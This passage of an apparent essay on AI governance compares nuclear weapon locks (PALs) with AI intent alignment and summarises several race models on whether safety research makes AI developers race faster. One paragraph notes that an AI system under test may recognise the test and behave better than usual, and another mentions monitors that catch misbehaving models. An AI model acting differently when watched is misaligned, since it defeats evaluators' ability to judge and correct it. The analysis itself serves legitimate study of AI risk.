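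The plan for locks probably helped Kennedy to resume supplying the allies in 1962, but the documents don't show that PALs made the European arsenal possible. Without the plan, he might have waited longer or sent fewer warheads, though Gilpatric's account of the commitments already made suggests that most of the warheads would have gone anyway.

Even if the locks had caused the whole increase, they might still have reduced the risk of unauthorised use, which they were designed to prevent. With twice as many weapons, the total risk falls as long as a lock cuts the risk for each weapon by more than half. But a lock does not reduce the chance that a president or an ally's government would decide to fight a nuclear war, and thousands of short-range weapons near a contested border may have made such a war easier to start.

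### Giving the locks to rivals

The United States had an interest in seeing Soviet weapons locked too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans just as surely as an ordered one. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) examines why countries only sometimes act on this interest. Between 1961 and 1963 American officials shared basic safety and security methods with the Soviet Union, including the idea of the PAL. From 1994 to 2007 the United States shared much more complex methods with Russia. But it withheld complex technology from China in the 1990s, and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003.

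The usual explanations are political drawbacks and the fear of spreading nuclear weapons, but Ding adds a technical one. A government can explain the idea of a coded lock in a speech, but an advanced PAL has to fit the inside of a particular warhead. Engineers from both sides therefore have to work together, and much of what they need to know is not in any manual. The helper might give away secrets about its own designs, and the recipient might fear that the lock contains a hidden switch that lets the helper disable the recipient's weapons. Ding argues that such transfers need trust built over years of technical cooperation, which American and Russian weapons scientists had developed but American and Chinese scientists had not had enough time to develop.

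Hecker, who directed Los Alamos in the 1980s and 1990s, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China had come late to nuclear safety and security and was eager to learn when the two countries began working together. Contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories broke down at the end of the 1990s, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The two countries later cooperated on civil nuclear security and opened a joint centre near Beijing in 2016. In 2024, their governments also agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit. NTI was still bringing experts from both countries together in July 2026.

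A different objection is that help could make a new nuclear state less careful. *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) compares three ways the United States could respond to a country that builds a bomb in defiance of the nonproliferation regime: keep condemning it in the hope that it disarms, attack it, or help it make its arsenal safer. Feaver and Niou point out that the regime makes unsafe arsenals more likely, because it denies these countries the materials they would need to make their weapons safer. But help rewards them for defying the regime, and it may also change how they handle their weapons.

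Suppose a government does not trust all its officers. It might keep its warheads in a central vault, apart from the missiles, so that no single unit could launch one. Launching would be slow in a war, but the weapons would be fairly safe in peacetime. With a good lock, the government could send assembled weapons to units near the border and rely on the code. Each weapon would be harder to misuse than an unlocked one in the same place, but thieves could reach it more easily than in the vault, and commanders would be under pressure to release the codes early in a crisis. The arsenal as a whole might then be more dangerous than it was in the vault without locks.

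This is the restraint argument applied to bombs. It is plausible, but the American record in Europe does not support it. The risky practice of keeping allied aircraft on alert with bombs attached began before there were any PALs, and in 1974 the United States took bombs off Greek and Turkish aircraft while it was extending the use of the locks. Russia is not a good test either, because it was reducing its arsenal under treaties, and for lack of money, during the years it received help.

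### Where the comparison with AI holds

PALs and intent alignment are both meant to make something dangerous act only as an authorised person wants. Both address loss of control but don't prevent misuse. A president who has the codes can start a war with locked weapons as easily as with unlocked ones. The pause of 1961 shows that people in charge of a powerful technology sometimes hold it back for fear of losing control, which readers of Wei Dai's argument about AI doubted. But pressure from allies, sales already made and a rival's weapons ended that pause before the locks arrived, and competing AI developers face similar pressures.

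The biggest difference is that a bomb has no goals. It won't search for its own code or persuade a guard to enter it. The lock only has to stop people, and engineers can test it by entering wrong codes and checking that the weapon stays disabled. But safety researchers testing an AI system have to allow for the possibility that it recognises the test and behaves better than usual. A closer equivalent to the PAL would be a password on the computers that run a model. This could keep thieves from using the model, but it would not affect what the model tried to do for people who had the password.

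The locks were also cheap, at roughly $6,000 each if the $23.4 million covered about 4,000 weapons. The armed forces objected to the risk of delay, and they got nothing they valued in return. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, by contrast, made it a better product. AI companies therefore have a stronger reason than generals had with PALs to adopt a working method of control, and to expand once they have it.

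They may also expand deployment before they have the means of control, as Kennedy did. But he knew what he was waiting for, because Wiesner could tell him what the locks would cost, when they would be finished and what they would not do. Nobody can yet say these things about a method for controlling an AI system much more capable than its operators.

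## Race models in which safety costs speed

The chatbot race and the nuclear deployments each had several causes, so neither isolates the effect of better control. A formal model is simple enough that a reader can change one assumption, keep the others, and see whether the total risk goes up or down, but it doesn't show how real companies behave. In the models here, precautions reduce a developer's speed or performance, so a less careful rival may win.

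### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out the best-known model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *x*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

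A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

μ sets how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. Dropping precautions can raise a team's score by at most 1. If μ is 10, skill will decide most races, but if μ is 0.1, a team can beat almost anybody by being slightly less careful.

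For each of three assumptions about what *n* teams know, Armstrong and colleagues looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *es* more than letting a rival win, since the prize counts only if there is no disaster. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If this value exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety.

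If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Skilled teams take more precautions because they are likely to win anyway.

If every team's skill is public, the most skilled team wins, but it has to keep the runner-up from undercutting it on safety. If the leader has safety *s* and a skill lead of Δ, the runner-up can win only by setting its own safety at *s* − Δ or lower, which gives it at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore gains nothing by undercutting as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. This means the leader can be careful when it is far ahead but takes almost no precautions when its lead is narrow.

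Suppose two teams have skills of 0.8 and 0.5, and μ and *e* are both 1. If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, both choose a safety of 0.5. The more skilled team wins, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each knows only its own skill, they choose 0.4 and 0.25. The more skilled team still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If both skills are public, the more skilled team chooses a safety of only 0.3, because with any more the other team could win by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%.

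Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that more information could make a race more dangerous. Adding teams also usually raised the risk. With five teams without such information instead of two, each would choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

### When safety gets cheaper

If researchers find a way to get the same safety with less loss of speed, a team's score becomes *x* − *ks*, where *k* is the speed lost per unit of safety (1 in the original model). Dividing every team's score by *k* doesn't change who wins, so the race is the same as one in which teams compete on *x*/*k* − *s*. This is the original race, except that skill now runs from 0 to μ/*k*. The payoffs stay the same because they depend only on who wins and how safe the winner is. Halving *k* is therefore equivalent to doubling μ.

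Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher μ lowers the danger under all three assumptions about information. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives μ a similar reading: when it is higher, firms probably have to sacrifice a smaller share of their score to reach a given level of safety. For two teams with μ and *e* at 1, averaging over all the skills they might have, Armstrong's formulas give these chances of disaster:

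| What the teams know | Safety at full cost | Safety at half cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own skill | 67% | 33% |
| Everybody's skill | 67% | 42% |

When safety slows the teams less, they choose more of it instead of going faster, because dropping a precaution gains them less of a lead. In the race between teams with skills of 0.8 and 0.5, where both skills are public, the leader's safety doubles from 0.3 to 0.6.

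So the best-known race model does not support the restraint argument if alignment research only reduces how much precautions slow teams down. It could support the argument if the prize for winning also grew. When teams know nothing, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*ken*), so doubling the enmity (*e*) cancels out halving the speed lost to precautions (*k*). Reliable control might raise enmity if it let the winner use its AI against everybody else.

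The result also depends on what the researchers discover, since a discovery might remove part of the danger without changing how much each precaution slows a team. Armstrong and colleagues did not examine this case, but their method can be applied to it. Suppose a discovery cuts the chance of disaster by a fifth at every level of precaution, and two ignorant teams are racing with μ and *e* at 1. Dropping a precaution gains a team the same lead as before but adds only four-fifths as much danger. At any given level of safety, the winner is also more likely to avoid disaster and enjoy the prize. The teams therefore lower their safety from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60% (0.8 × 0.75).

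A bigger discovery of the same kind has the opposite effect. If it removes four-fifths of the danger, the teams drop all their other precautions, but the chance of disaster is only 20%. In this example, a discovery that removes half the danger leaves the chance of disaster unchanged.

Both kinds of discovery seem possible in AI. A faster way to test a model before release would be the first kind, because it would reduce the time a precaution takes. A training method that made every model somewhat more obedient, even if its developer tested it carelessly, would be closer to the second kind. The restraint argument is stronger for the second kind, but only while the solution is partial.

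### Safety discoveries spent on performance

In August 2022, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe wrote a working paper on this problem using their safety-performance tradeoff model. In the model, each developer chooses a point on a curve that shows the greatest performance available at each level of safety. A developer that accepts more danger can build a more capable system, which is more likely to beat its rivals and is worth more if nothing goes wrong.

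A safety discovery moves the curve so that a system with the same performance is safer. But developers can also move along the new curve to a more capable and riskier system. In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the model with Trager, calls this *risk compensation*, taking more risk because a safeguard makes risky acts less dangerous. Seat belts may encourage it too, but they usually still provide some benefit, whereas competition between developers can eliminate the benefit of a safety discovery entirely.

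In a much simpler model with invented numbers, two developers each choose a level of performance, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. Each point of performance adds one percentage point to the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster. A developer gains only if it wins and there is no disaster.

When the two developers perform equally well, one that raises its performance by 1% improves its chance of winning by about half a percent, in relative terms. It should keep raising performance until another 1% increase also reduces its chance of avoiding disaster by half a percent. This happens at about 33 points of performance, where the chance of disaster is one in three.

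Suppose a discovery now halves the danger of each point. The same calculation still gives a risk of one in three, so both developers go up to about 67 points and the world is no safer. This could be true even if the discovery completely solved loss of control, provided that misuse was half of the original danger. The total risk would still be one in three, but all of it would come from misuse, so the risk of misuse would have doubled.

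Then suppose nobody can build a system above 80 points, and a second discovery halves the danger of each point again. The developers would like to build a system at 133 points but have to stop at 80, where the chance of disaster is 20%. Modeling Cooperation calls such a limit a *performance boundary*. Once developers reach it, they can't trade added safety for more performance, so further discoveries always lower the risk.

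This model implies that safety research may do the most good when developers are reckless, because they are already going as fast as they can and can't respond to it by speeding up. More careful developers have given up some speed for safety, and might speed up if research made that less dangerous. If Wei Dai's critics are right that AI companies don't wait for safety problems to be solved, the model gives a reason to welcome alignment research.

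A discovery can also make the total risk higher than if nobody had made it. According to Modeling Cooperation, this happens only if the discovery improves safety at every level of performance and a particular kind of formula determines who wins the race. The group considers both conditions restrictive and thinks the outcome is highly unlikely in practice. A discovery that helps only with less capable systems avoids the problem, since a developer loses the benefit by moving to a more capable one.

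### States that can wait

In Armstrong's model, no team can stay out of the race until the technology is safer. Waiting is central to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's technical knowledge is at one of three levels and has some chance of rising by one level in every period. A state can deploy the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. A state at the highest level can deploy safely and is certain to win if it gets the chance to deploy.

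In one of their examples, a state starts one level ahead, and losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. Each state has a 25% chance of learning more in each period. Deploying the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. What happens depends on the risk of the most capable version:

- Above about 20%, both states hold back at first. If the second state catches up, both deploy the weaker version. The rules of the model imply an overall chance of disaster of about 4%.
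- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version and the other state waits, but both use their most capable version if they draw level. At 18%, this gives an overall chance of about 9%.
- Below about 17%, both states deploy their most capable version immediately. At 15%, the overall chance is about 16%.

If engineers reduce the risk of each deployment from 22% to 15%, the chance that the race ends in disaster roughly quadruples. Reducing the risk further lowers that chance, but even with a 5% risk per deployment, the overall chance of disaster would be slightly more than 5%. These figures already assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available.

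In this precise form of the restraint argument, both states hold back because they fear a shared disaster, until a partial improvement in safety removes their reason to wait. When Stafford and colleagues set enmity higher, the states kept deploying at higher levels of risk, so safety research had less restraint to undo. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing small safety improvements with rival powers until the improvements are large enough to make a substantial difference. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have been reluctant to field for fear of a mistake. However, the model makes waiting unusually attractive because knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the states do and eventually removes all the danger.

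### Compute, secrecy and the number of firms

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) considers another influence on the cost of safety besides safety research: the price of *compute*, the processing power that developers buy for both performance and safety. Performance is *p* = *B*·*X*ₚ^β, where *X*ₚ is the compute spent on it. The odds of avoiding disaster are *A*·*X*ₛ^α·*p*^−θ, where *X*ₛ is the compute spent on safety and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with four-to-one odds of avoiding disaster quadruples the compute it spends on both performance and safety. If θ is 1.5, its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 80% to about 74%. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises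 to about 85%. Jensen and colleagues note that θ may be low or even negative when customers want only safe products, which resembles what happened when OpenAI trained its models to follow instructions. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because that developer can win while still spending enough on safety. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes the race less safe.

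Information about rivals also affects how much safety developers give up. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but drastically cut safety to win if they are nearly level. The first effect is usually stronger, so a race with public information is usually less risky than one in which each state knows only its own capability. The exception is a highly *decisive* race, where a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. Armstrong's race is as decisive as possible, since the highest score always wins, which may explain why information looks more harmful there. Information also affects how much it helps to reduce the speed lost to safety. In the table above, halving that loss helped least when both teams knew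 everybody's skill.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect the result to be worse than if nobody built the technology. As Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. This is a serious problem for the premise that fear slows competitors down, because these firms are afraid and race anyway. Extra resources always bring the technology sooner, but whether they make it safer or more dangerous depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on. The article suggests they are more likely to help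 when there are few firms. A safety method that needs fewer resources would free some for other uses, so its effect might also depend on the number of firms.

### Assumptions that change the answer

A safety discovery can backfire even without competition. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a single laboratory that chooses how capable an AI to build after seeing how much safety work others have done. If the people there think life without AI would be as bad as a catastrophe, they take just enough extra risk to cancel the benefit of that work. If they think life without AI would be better than a catastrophe, they have a reason to hold back, but the safety work weakens that reason and can lower the chance of survival.

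Risk compensation also depends on the order of events. *Notes on risk compensation* finds none if the laboratory fixes its plans before the outside work arrives and cannot change them. AI companies only partly fit this case, since they can't easily redesign a model shortly before its release but can plan the next one around what researchers have just discovered.

Another assumption is that safety research does not shift the performance boundary. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that such research might help developers build more capable systems, which would bring back some risk compensation. Training chatbots with human feedback made them both more obedient and more useful, which suggests that safety research can improve capabilities.

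Most of these models describe a contest to finish first and largely leave out how long the danger lasts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets danger build up over time. In its model, more productive safety research makes companies race faster but can still cut the total risk from 75% to 44%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that faster safety progress favours holding back but does not rule out a race. The numbers in all these examples are illustrative, and *Information in risky technology races* warns against relying too heavily on any single model, including its own. Choosing between the models would require knowing how much extra risk developers actually take when a safety method improves.

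## Race models in which a disaster ends the race for everyone

A company that causes a global catastrophe loses its own business along with everyone else's, so even a selfish company has some reason to be careful. In the autumn of 2026 economists published two models that show when this reason is strong enough to slow a race. The competitors in these models know how large the danger is, pay nothing to develop AI, and face no laws or shortages. Premises 1 and 4 of the restraint argument are therefore true by assumption, since competitors fear a disaster and nothing else slows them. The assumptions leave open how much the fear slows them and what happens when safety research reduces that fear.

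### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University, describes two firms that each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A firm that develops at full speed for one unit of time gains one unit of capability.

Safety work separately raises a threshold, the highest capability that is safe to build, at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a *hazard rate* λ, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Even if development pauses, the danger lasts until safety work catches up, because the AI that passed the threshold still exists.

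*Pacing* means advancing capability no faster than safety work can keep up. In this model, two pacing firms stay exactly on the threshold and advance at speed *g*.

Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit by α and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits but does them no other harm. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the firms would hold back more easily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

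### When firms race and when they pace

Suppose the two firms are both at the threshold and the hazard is constant above it. Their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) if both pace and α − β if both race, but racing also risks a disaster, at the rate λ, that would end the profits. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate of expected profits, and the risk of disaster subtracts λ.

If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is worth more to both firms than pacing. Pacing then can't last, because either firm can get at least the racing payoff by going to full speed, whatever its rival does.

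If λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms would be better off pacing, but they may still race. If a firm is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race regardless, it can avoid the danger until the rival catches up by slowing to *g*. But the rival keeps growing, so the leader gives up the full (1 − *g*)α of its own growth. If λ is below (1 − *g*)α, the leader races too, and each firm's expectation that the other will race is correct.

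If λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium.

| Hazard λ | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

These results use a stricter condition than the Nash equilibrium in the earlier models, because each firm's plan must be its best reply from every position the race could reach, not only from the start. If the hazard grows as the firms move further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would make a race from the threshold worth the same to the firms.

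In the middle range, a firm that would like to slow down can still end up racing. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A leader that paces until its rival catches up, and then races, earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start. This small loss is enough to make a leader that expects a race join in.

### Less danger or faster safety work

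If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 1.2, firms that start level choose the threshold pace, and there is no risk of disaster.

Now suppose researchers find a method that makes any AI above the threshold two-thirds less dangerous, which lowers the hazard to 0.4. Racing still adds 0.5 to the growth of profits, which is now more than the hazard, so the firms race. The chance of disaster is 1 − e^−0.4, or 33%, by time 1 and 86% by time 5.

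This is a stark case of the restraint argument, because making the AI less dangerous takes the world from no risk to a probable disaster. Once the race has begun, further reductions in the hazard lower the risk. At a hazard of 0.01, the chance of disaster is 1% by time 1 and 5% by time 5. But it never returns to zero, where it was when the firms were too afraid to race.

If the hazard stays at 0.4 and safety work speeds up instead, so that *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.85, the cutoffs fall to 0.15 and 0.30 and the firms pace again. Racing would now add only 0.15 to the growth of their profits, which isn't worth a hazard of 0.4. Capability advances at 0.85 with no risk, compared with 0.5 when the firms were pacing at a hazard of 1.2.

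Lowering the danger and speeding up safety work therefore have opposite effects on restraint. When the hazard is constant, the outcome depends on the ratio λ/(1 − *g*). Pacing is possible if this ratio is at least α − β, and racing from every position stops being an equilibrium once it exceeds α. In the example, the ratio starts at 2.4, falls to 0.8 when the danger shrinks, and rises to about 2.7 when safety work speeds up. A research programme that halved both λ and 1 − *g* would leave the ratio unchanged, so the firms would have the same reason to hold back.

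"Solving alignment" could mean raising *g* or lowering λ. Fudenberg and Koh give the state of alignment research as an example of the threshold, so for them faster research raises *g*. AI agents that do alignment research, like those Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested, might also raise *g* if they can work on problems that no benchmark measures. But a monitor that catches some misbehaving models before they do damage would lower λ, because it reduces the harm from AI that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

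A single breakthrough might instead move the threshold forward once. In the example with *g* at 0.5, a jump of one unit would let the firms race safely for two units of time before they reached the threshold. After that, they would pace or race as they would have without the breakthrough. A full solution would put the threshold beyond any capability the firms could build, so they would race forever with no danger of losing control. In this model, the restraint argument works only for partial solutions that make unsafe AI less dangerous without bringing safe AI much closer.

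### Where the firms start and how the danger grows

In the example, fear produced perfect safety partly because the firms began on the threshold. Firms that begin above it have to wait for safety work to catch up, and while they wait they earn less than they could and remain in danger. With a hazard of 1.2, *g* at 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which Fudenberg and Koh use in their illustrations, their formulas imply that firms level with each other will wait only if they are less than about 0.09 units above the threshold, and will otherwise keep racing. Even a large danger may therefore fail to restrain companies whose models are already well ahead of safety research.

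The benefit of faster safety work also depends on how the danger grows. When the hazard is constant, it appears in full as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If it rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, firms that race while safety work is very fast stay close to the threshold. The race is then not very dangerous at first, so they have less reason to avoid it. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case racing can remain an equilibrium even as *g* approaches 1. With α, β and the discount rate as above, pacing is impossible at any *g* if each unit of distance adds less than 2 to the hazard.

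Such a race can still be dangerous if it lasts long enough. If *g* is 0.99 and each unit of distance adds 2 to the hazard, the chance of disaster rises from 1% by time 1 to 63% by time 10. The firms largely ignore the later danger because they discount the future so heavily. More patient firms would be more willing to pace.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

So far, each firm has always been able to see its rival's capability. But real companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it. The model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after the lag. A firm that secretly stops pacing builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond, and keeps it through the race that follows.

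When the hazard is between the cutoffs, what keeps each firm pacing is the prospect that its rival will start racing if it finds out about a breach. Pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short. In the example with *g* at 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard λ | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
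| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

If safety research lowers the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6, pacing remains possible only if the firms learn of each other's progress about seven times sooner. A partial safety method might therefore require better monitoring, even if it doesn't reduce the danger enough to start a race by itself.

Hidden capabilities also weaken the result for high hazards. Fudenberg and Koh find that once there is a lag, joint racing is always a Nash equilibrium, though they do not apply the stricter test here. Fear of disaster therefore makes pacing possible but does not ensure it. If a firm is level with a rival that will race regardless, slowing down does not reduce the danger, because the rival's AI creates it anyway.

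Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators such as METR who work inside the company. Poor information also does harm in their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) model, where a firm that stops developing cannot start again. If the risk is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. When they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

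### Three laboratories and a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Texas A&M University economist Li Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. No speed is completely safe in this model. Each laboratory spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, a fixed share of its choosing on improving capability, and the rest on serving customers. If all three spend 50% on capability, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

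Keeping a model in use adds some risk of disaster every month, and training a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet, adds risk with each step up in capability. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces both risks. A slower laboratory therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer there. Delay lowers the total risk only if the extra knowledge removes more risk than the extra time adds.

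Each laboratory tries to maximise

*U* = e^−*H* × e^−*rT* × (*B* + Π*p*).

*H* is the *cumulative hazard*, the hazard rate added up over the whole takeoff and averaged over the laboratories, and e^−*H* is the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe. *T* is the number of months the laboratory takes to finish, and *r* is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. *B* is what every laboratory keeps if there is no catastrophe. Π is an extra prize, worth three times *B*, for the laboratory that becomes the commercial leader, and *p* is the laboratory's chance of winning it. A laboratory that finishes a year before two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

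### The hurdle for one more month of delay

Waiting one more month reduces a laboratory's payoff by 0.25% through discounting and by another 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to take the prize, for a total of 2.75%. But the laboratory slows only its own development, so it gains only a third of the safety it would if all three waited. It therefore accepts the delay only if a month's wait by all three would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0825, which is three times 2.75%.

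Gan writes this hurdle as *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of laboratories, π is the prize's share of everything at stake (one half here), and κ measures how much a head start helps. At his κ of 0.075, each month ahead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08.

At full speed the cumulative hazard is 1.39, so removing 0.0825 would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. When a month's delay would reduce the risk by only this much, no single laboratory finds it worthwhile, so the laboratories race.

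A common rule for all three laboratories would have a hurdle of only 0.25%, because if they all wait together, none loses ground in the contest for the prize and each gets the full benefit of the lower danger. The rule that maximized their joint payoff would lengthen takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule could add no more than a year, the chance would still fall to 47%.

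Much of the difference comes from competition for the prize. If speed did not affect who won, the laboratories would take 55 months without any rule, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. They understand the danger and would slow down a great deal if they could do so together, but their desire to win outweighs most of their fear.

### What happens when safety research improves

Gan tests what the laboratories would do if safety research added knowledge faster. With 25% faster learning, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same speed. But they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the higher rates of learning he tested, the extra speed cancels 26–34% of the gain in safety.

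| Safety learning, compared with the baseline | Risk at the old speed | Capability share the laboratories choose | Risk at the new speed | Share of the gain given back |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.75 times | 86% | 95% | 89% | – |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The laboratories speed up, as the restraint argument predicts, but total risk still falls every time learning improves. When learning doubles, the speed-up cancels only a limited part of that fall, partly because the laboratories have reached the maximum of 95%, with the other 5% reserved for safety.

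Worse learning also makes laboratories race faster. Waiting another month adds little protection if safety research achieves little, or if it achieves so much that less danger is left to remove. Gan's baseline happens to lie close to the point between these extremes where a racing laboratory gains most from waiting, so a large change in learning in either direction makes laboratories race faster. If he had started with poor learning, a modest improvement would have slowed the race.

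The same equations can show what happens if a discovery halves the danger at every moment, which is closer to lowering λ in the other model. At the old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 50%. The laboratories would then speed up to the maximum of 95%, raising the chance of catastrophe to about 57%. This would undo roughly a quarter of the gain, far less than in Fudenberg and Koh's example, where lowering the hazard from 1.2 to 0.4 started a race where there had been none.

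Better alignment might also raise the prize, since customers pay more for AI they can trust. Gan does not combine the two changes, but the worst case can be calculated from the 95% limit. If learning were 25% better and the prize were so large that everybody developed at the maximum speed, his formulas would give a 72% chance of catastrophe. That is three percentage points lower than with neither change, whereas better learning at the old speed would lower the chance by twelve points.

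### The White House accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI firms signed in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. He concludes that it will not slow the race. It doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so each still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. In the model, they continue to spend 50% of their computing power on capability.

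The audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more for safety. If they led every company to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would put the remaining 75% into capability. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, the companies would again offset 26–34% of the gain.

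A voluntary promise to slow down would not hold either, because each company would gain by breaking it. If one company kept a promise to cut its capability research almost to zero, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one from binding all three companies to the same limit.

Gan's conclusion about speed follows from how he represents the accord. An audit that persuaded a board to hold back a dangerous AI system would slow that company, but Gan's model leaves out this effect. It also does not measure how well the controls and audits work.

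### Numbers that Gan assumed

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of laboratories from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation. The group offered them as example numbers, and none of the main inputs comes from measuring how laboratories behave. The group also said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment would be.

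The give-back figures depend on how productive safety research is, which Gan estimated indirectly from the same example. The AI Futures Project suggested that regulation based on outside risk assessments might lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would have the same effect and calculated how fast safety research would need to add knowledge to make this true.

He also assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize, a doubling of computing power every six months, and an even split between the two sources of danger. He then chose κ so that the laboratories would race at 50%. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be for companies to choose this speed, given his other assumptions. It can't show that they would choose it.

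The results hold under some changes in assumptions but not others. If takeoff takes 36 months, laboratories that race at 50% speed still have a 75% chance of catastrophe, against 4% under a common rule. But if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the shared danger would push laboratories past 50% even without a contest, so a contest cannot explain that speed. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the danger from AI at 5% to 10%, though these estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff. If the prize is a quarter of what is at stake instead of half, with κ unchanged, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

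### Why the models disagree

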